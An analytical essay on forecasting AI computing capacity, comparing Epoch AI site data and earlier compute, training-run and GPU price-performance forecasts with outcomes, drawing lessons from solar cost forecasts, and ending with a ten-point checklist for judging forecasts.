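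Construction plans provide a separate check. The roughly 50 sites in Epoch AI's June data would hold about 27 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, counting the latest stage due at each site by then. They had 5.2 million running in March 2026, so this is growth of 2.6-fold a year. If these sites still held 26% of the world's capacity, as they did in March, about 105 million H100-equivalents would be running worldwide. But their share is probably rising, because the database concentrates on very large sites, and some sites will be late. Both would make the worldwide total lower. Unannounced sites could add to it, but few could open in time. The lower half of the middle range, around 86 to 97 million, seems most likely.

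### How earlier compute forecasts have done

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected in 2025 that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. It started from xAI's Colossus, at about 300 megawatts (MW) in March 2025. With power doubling every 13 months, the leading system would have reached about 870 MW by November 2026, but Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW. The leading system's computing performance rose 7.4-fold over those 20 months, compared with the 4.6-fold rise the trend implied.

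The trend fell short partly because it includes government and university machines, whose performance grew more slowly. But even the 2.7-fold yearly growth of company systems would have given only a 5.2-fold rise. Companies had also begun building much larger sites just as the data ended. The forecast of 9 GW looks achievable, since power now has to grow by only 74% a year to reach it on time. However, the forecast is sensitive to rounding, and doubling every 12 months instead of 13 would turn 8.6 GW into 11.4 GW.

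**Training runs in 2030.** In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, continuing growth of about fourfold a year. It estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a network of US sites, 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
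| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit on training compute. The forecast for training compute is roughly on track. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and a year later Grok 4 used about 12 times as much, well ahead of the trend of fourfold growth a year. By December 2026 the trend reaches about 10^27 FLOP. No public estimate for a training run is that high, but companies disclose so little that such a run may already have happened.

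The power forecast was much too low. Epoch AI projected about 30 GW of capacity for AI in US data centers by 2030. The United States already had about 32 GW in late 2026, with a plausible range of 19 to 49 GW, if its share of the world's AI power capacity matches its 72% share of AI compute. The projection assumed that total US data center capacity would grow by 15% a year, a rate based largely on forecasts by utilities and banks. Epoch AI called this approach conservative.

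**The AI 2027 compute forecast.** *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its supplement on compute, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The 2025 figure is only 10% below Epoch AI's 20 million because two errors partly canceled out. Dean put the total at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million, whereas Epoch AI's data imply fewer than 7 million, and he expected it to double in 2025, but it tripled. He had assumed that packaging and memory would limit growth in chip production, measured by silicon area, to 65% a year. If 2026 sales followed the trend, his figure for the end of that year is about a quarter too low.

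Dean's forecasts for the leading company were close. His growth rate implies that OpenAI would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.7 million. He also expected the leader to use about 10 GW by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

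His estimate of 15 GW for all AI data centers in 2025 is harder to judge. It is close to the 17 GW that the chips sold by then would draw on average, but only half the roughly 30 GW they would need at peak.

A good compute forecast doesn't guarantee a good forecast of AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, even though the world had slightly more compute than Dean expected. The project also expected growth in training compute to slow.

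**GPU price-performance.** In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years around 2025. Epoch AI's 2022 study of past GPUs supported that rate, while "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that GPU performance improves 25-fold every five years.

Cotra's rate implies that performance per dollar rose 2.1 times from early 2023 to late 2025. Huang's law would imply 5.9 times if it applied to performance per dollar, which is a stronger claim than the law itself. The actual gain, measured by total processing performance, was 2.5 times, so Cotra's rate gave a gain only about 15% too low. But the gap grows with time. Over ten years, doubling every 2.5 years gives 16 times as much computing per dollar, while growth of 49% a year gives 54 times.

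The 2022 study measured 32-bit arithmetic, and for data center chips the same rate of doubling every 2.5 years was too optimistic on that measure. Between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, 32-bit performance per dollar rose only 1.6-fold, compared with the 12-fold that rate would have given. Chip designers had focused on matrix units and shorter number formats instead. A forecast can therefore be too low for AI and far too high for other computing.

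### Solar forecasts and experience curves

Energy forecasters have a longer record of mistakes. In 2009, the International Energy Agency's main scenario showed the world reaching 244 GW of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had 2,393 GW by the end of 2025, almost ten times the figure for 2030. The agency's scenarios repeatedly showed new installations leveling off while the real market kept growing. The agency says its scenarios show where stated policies would lead and are not predictions, but many readers used them as forecasts.

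Cost forecasts were too cautious as well. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

Simple extrapolation would have been much more accurate for that decade, but it has been less accurate since. Between 2010 and 2022, the average levelised cost of solar electricity fell from $408 to $50 per megawatt-hour, or 16% a year. Extending that decline to 2025 gives about $30, but the actual cost was $44.

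In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested such methods more systematically on 62 technologies. For each past date, they used several formulas to forecast later costs from only the data available by then, and compared the errors. Wright's law did best, but a version of Moore's law applied to costs came very close because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. Farmer and Lafond tested their random-walk version of Moore's law on 53 technologies and found that it predicted the size of forecast errors well. Way and colleagues then used these methods to forecast the costs of solar, wind and batteries with realistic ranges.

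The method of calculating errors also applies to AI chips, since the data behind these studies include transistors and computer memory, but the learning rates are harder to apply. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, cumulative sales of AI computing capacity rose about 12-fold, and the price of a unit of 8-bit performance roughly halved. The price therefore fell about 17% per doubling of cumulative sales, close to the 20% for solar modules. But the H100's price fell only about 6% for each doubling of its sales, so most of the gain came from replacing one chip design with another.

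Solar modules are also a fairly uniform product from many competing manufacturers, with a record covering 50 years. The record for AI chips covers three years, and a few companies sell most of them at high margins. A 17% learning rate is a reasonable assumption for one scenario, but there is too little evidence to base a forecast on it alone.

### What nobody outside the companies can observe

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Errors can be larger when a key figure is secret, as with Amazon's Trainium2 chips, where the estimate was almost 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed. These are the main gaps and the direction in which each is likely to push an estimate:

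| Missing information | What analysts use instead | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in confidential chip contracts | News reports and analysts' estimates | If large buyers get secret discounts, the number of chips and performance per dollar are both too low |
| Utilisation inside AI laboratories | A few published training runs, mostly around 40% | Useful work is probably too high, because companies tend to publish their successes |
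| Unpublished algorithms | Public papers and released models | The leading companies' algorithmic efficiency is too low |
| Chips waiting for power | An assumed delay of one or two quarters | Available compute is too high if delays have grown |
| Retired and broken chips | An assumption that there are none | The total is slightly too high |
| Chips from smaller makers | Nothing | The total is slightly too low |
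| Compute used in the newest training runs | The largest run with a public estimate | The record is too low |

These biases may not cancel out. As with chip prices, a constant percentage error distorts the level but not the growth rate, so low utilisation affects the growth of useful computing only if utilisation changes over time.

A company's total capacity also doesn't show how it divides its chips between research, training and serving customers. Someone who assumes that training gets a constant share will misjudge the next model's training compute if that share changes, for example overestimating it if a larger share of the chips goes to research or customers.

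### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Find out what the number counts. Chips sold, chips running, the largest site and a single training run all grow at different rates. The unit matters too. Over 18 months, the latest yearly rates from Epoch AI would give 4.2-fold growth in computing capacity but 9.9-fold growth in capacity for agentic inference.
2. Calculate the yearly growth factor the forecast implies, then divide it by a plausible gain in performance per dollar. What remains is the required growth in spending. Work out the final year's bill and ask who could pay it.
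3. Move the starting date by a year, or remove the newest chip generation. If the answer changes a lot, the trend is too short to support a precise forecast.
4. Check what the interval includes. Many intervals cover only the scatter around a line and leave out errors in the data, a possible break, and the choice of method.
5. For any date within about two years, ask for a list of sites. The buildings should already be under construction, with a known source of power, and the forecast should allow for some of them to be late.
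6. Look for improvements that enter twice, such as lower precision in both the hardware and the software factor.
7. Replace the least certain input with its low and high values. In most forecasts of effective compute, that input is algorithmic efficiency.
8. Look up the forecaster's earlier work, and compare each step with the record as well as the final number. Dean's total for 2025 was nearly right even though its starting point and growth rate were both wrong.
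9. Consider who gains if people believe the forecast. Chip makers, cloud companies and utilities all have reasons to predict high demand.
10. Ask what result within the next year would show that the forecast is wrong. For the projection to January 2028, sales in the first half of 2027 are a good test. If they are less than about twice those of a year earlier, growth is closer to the low case than to the middle one.
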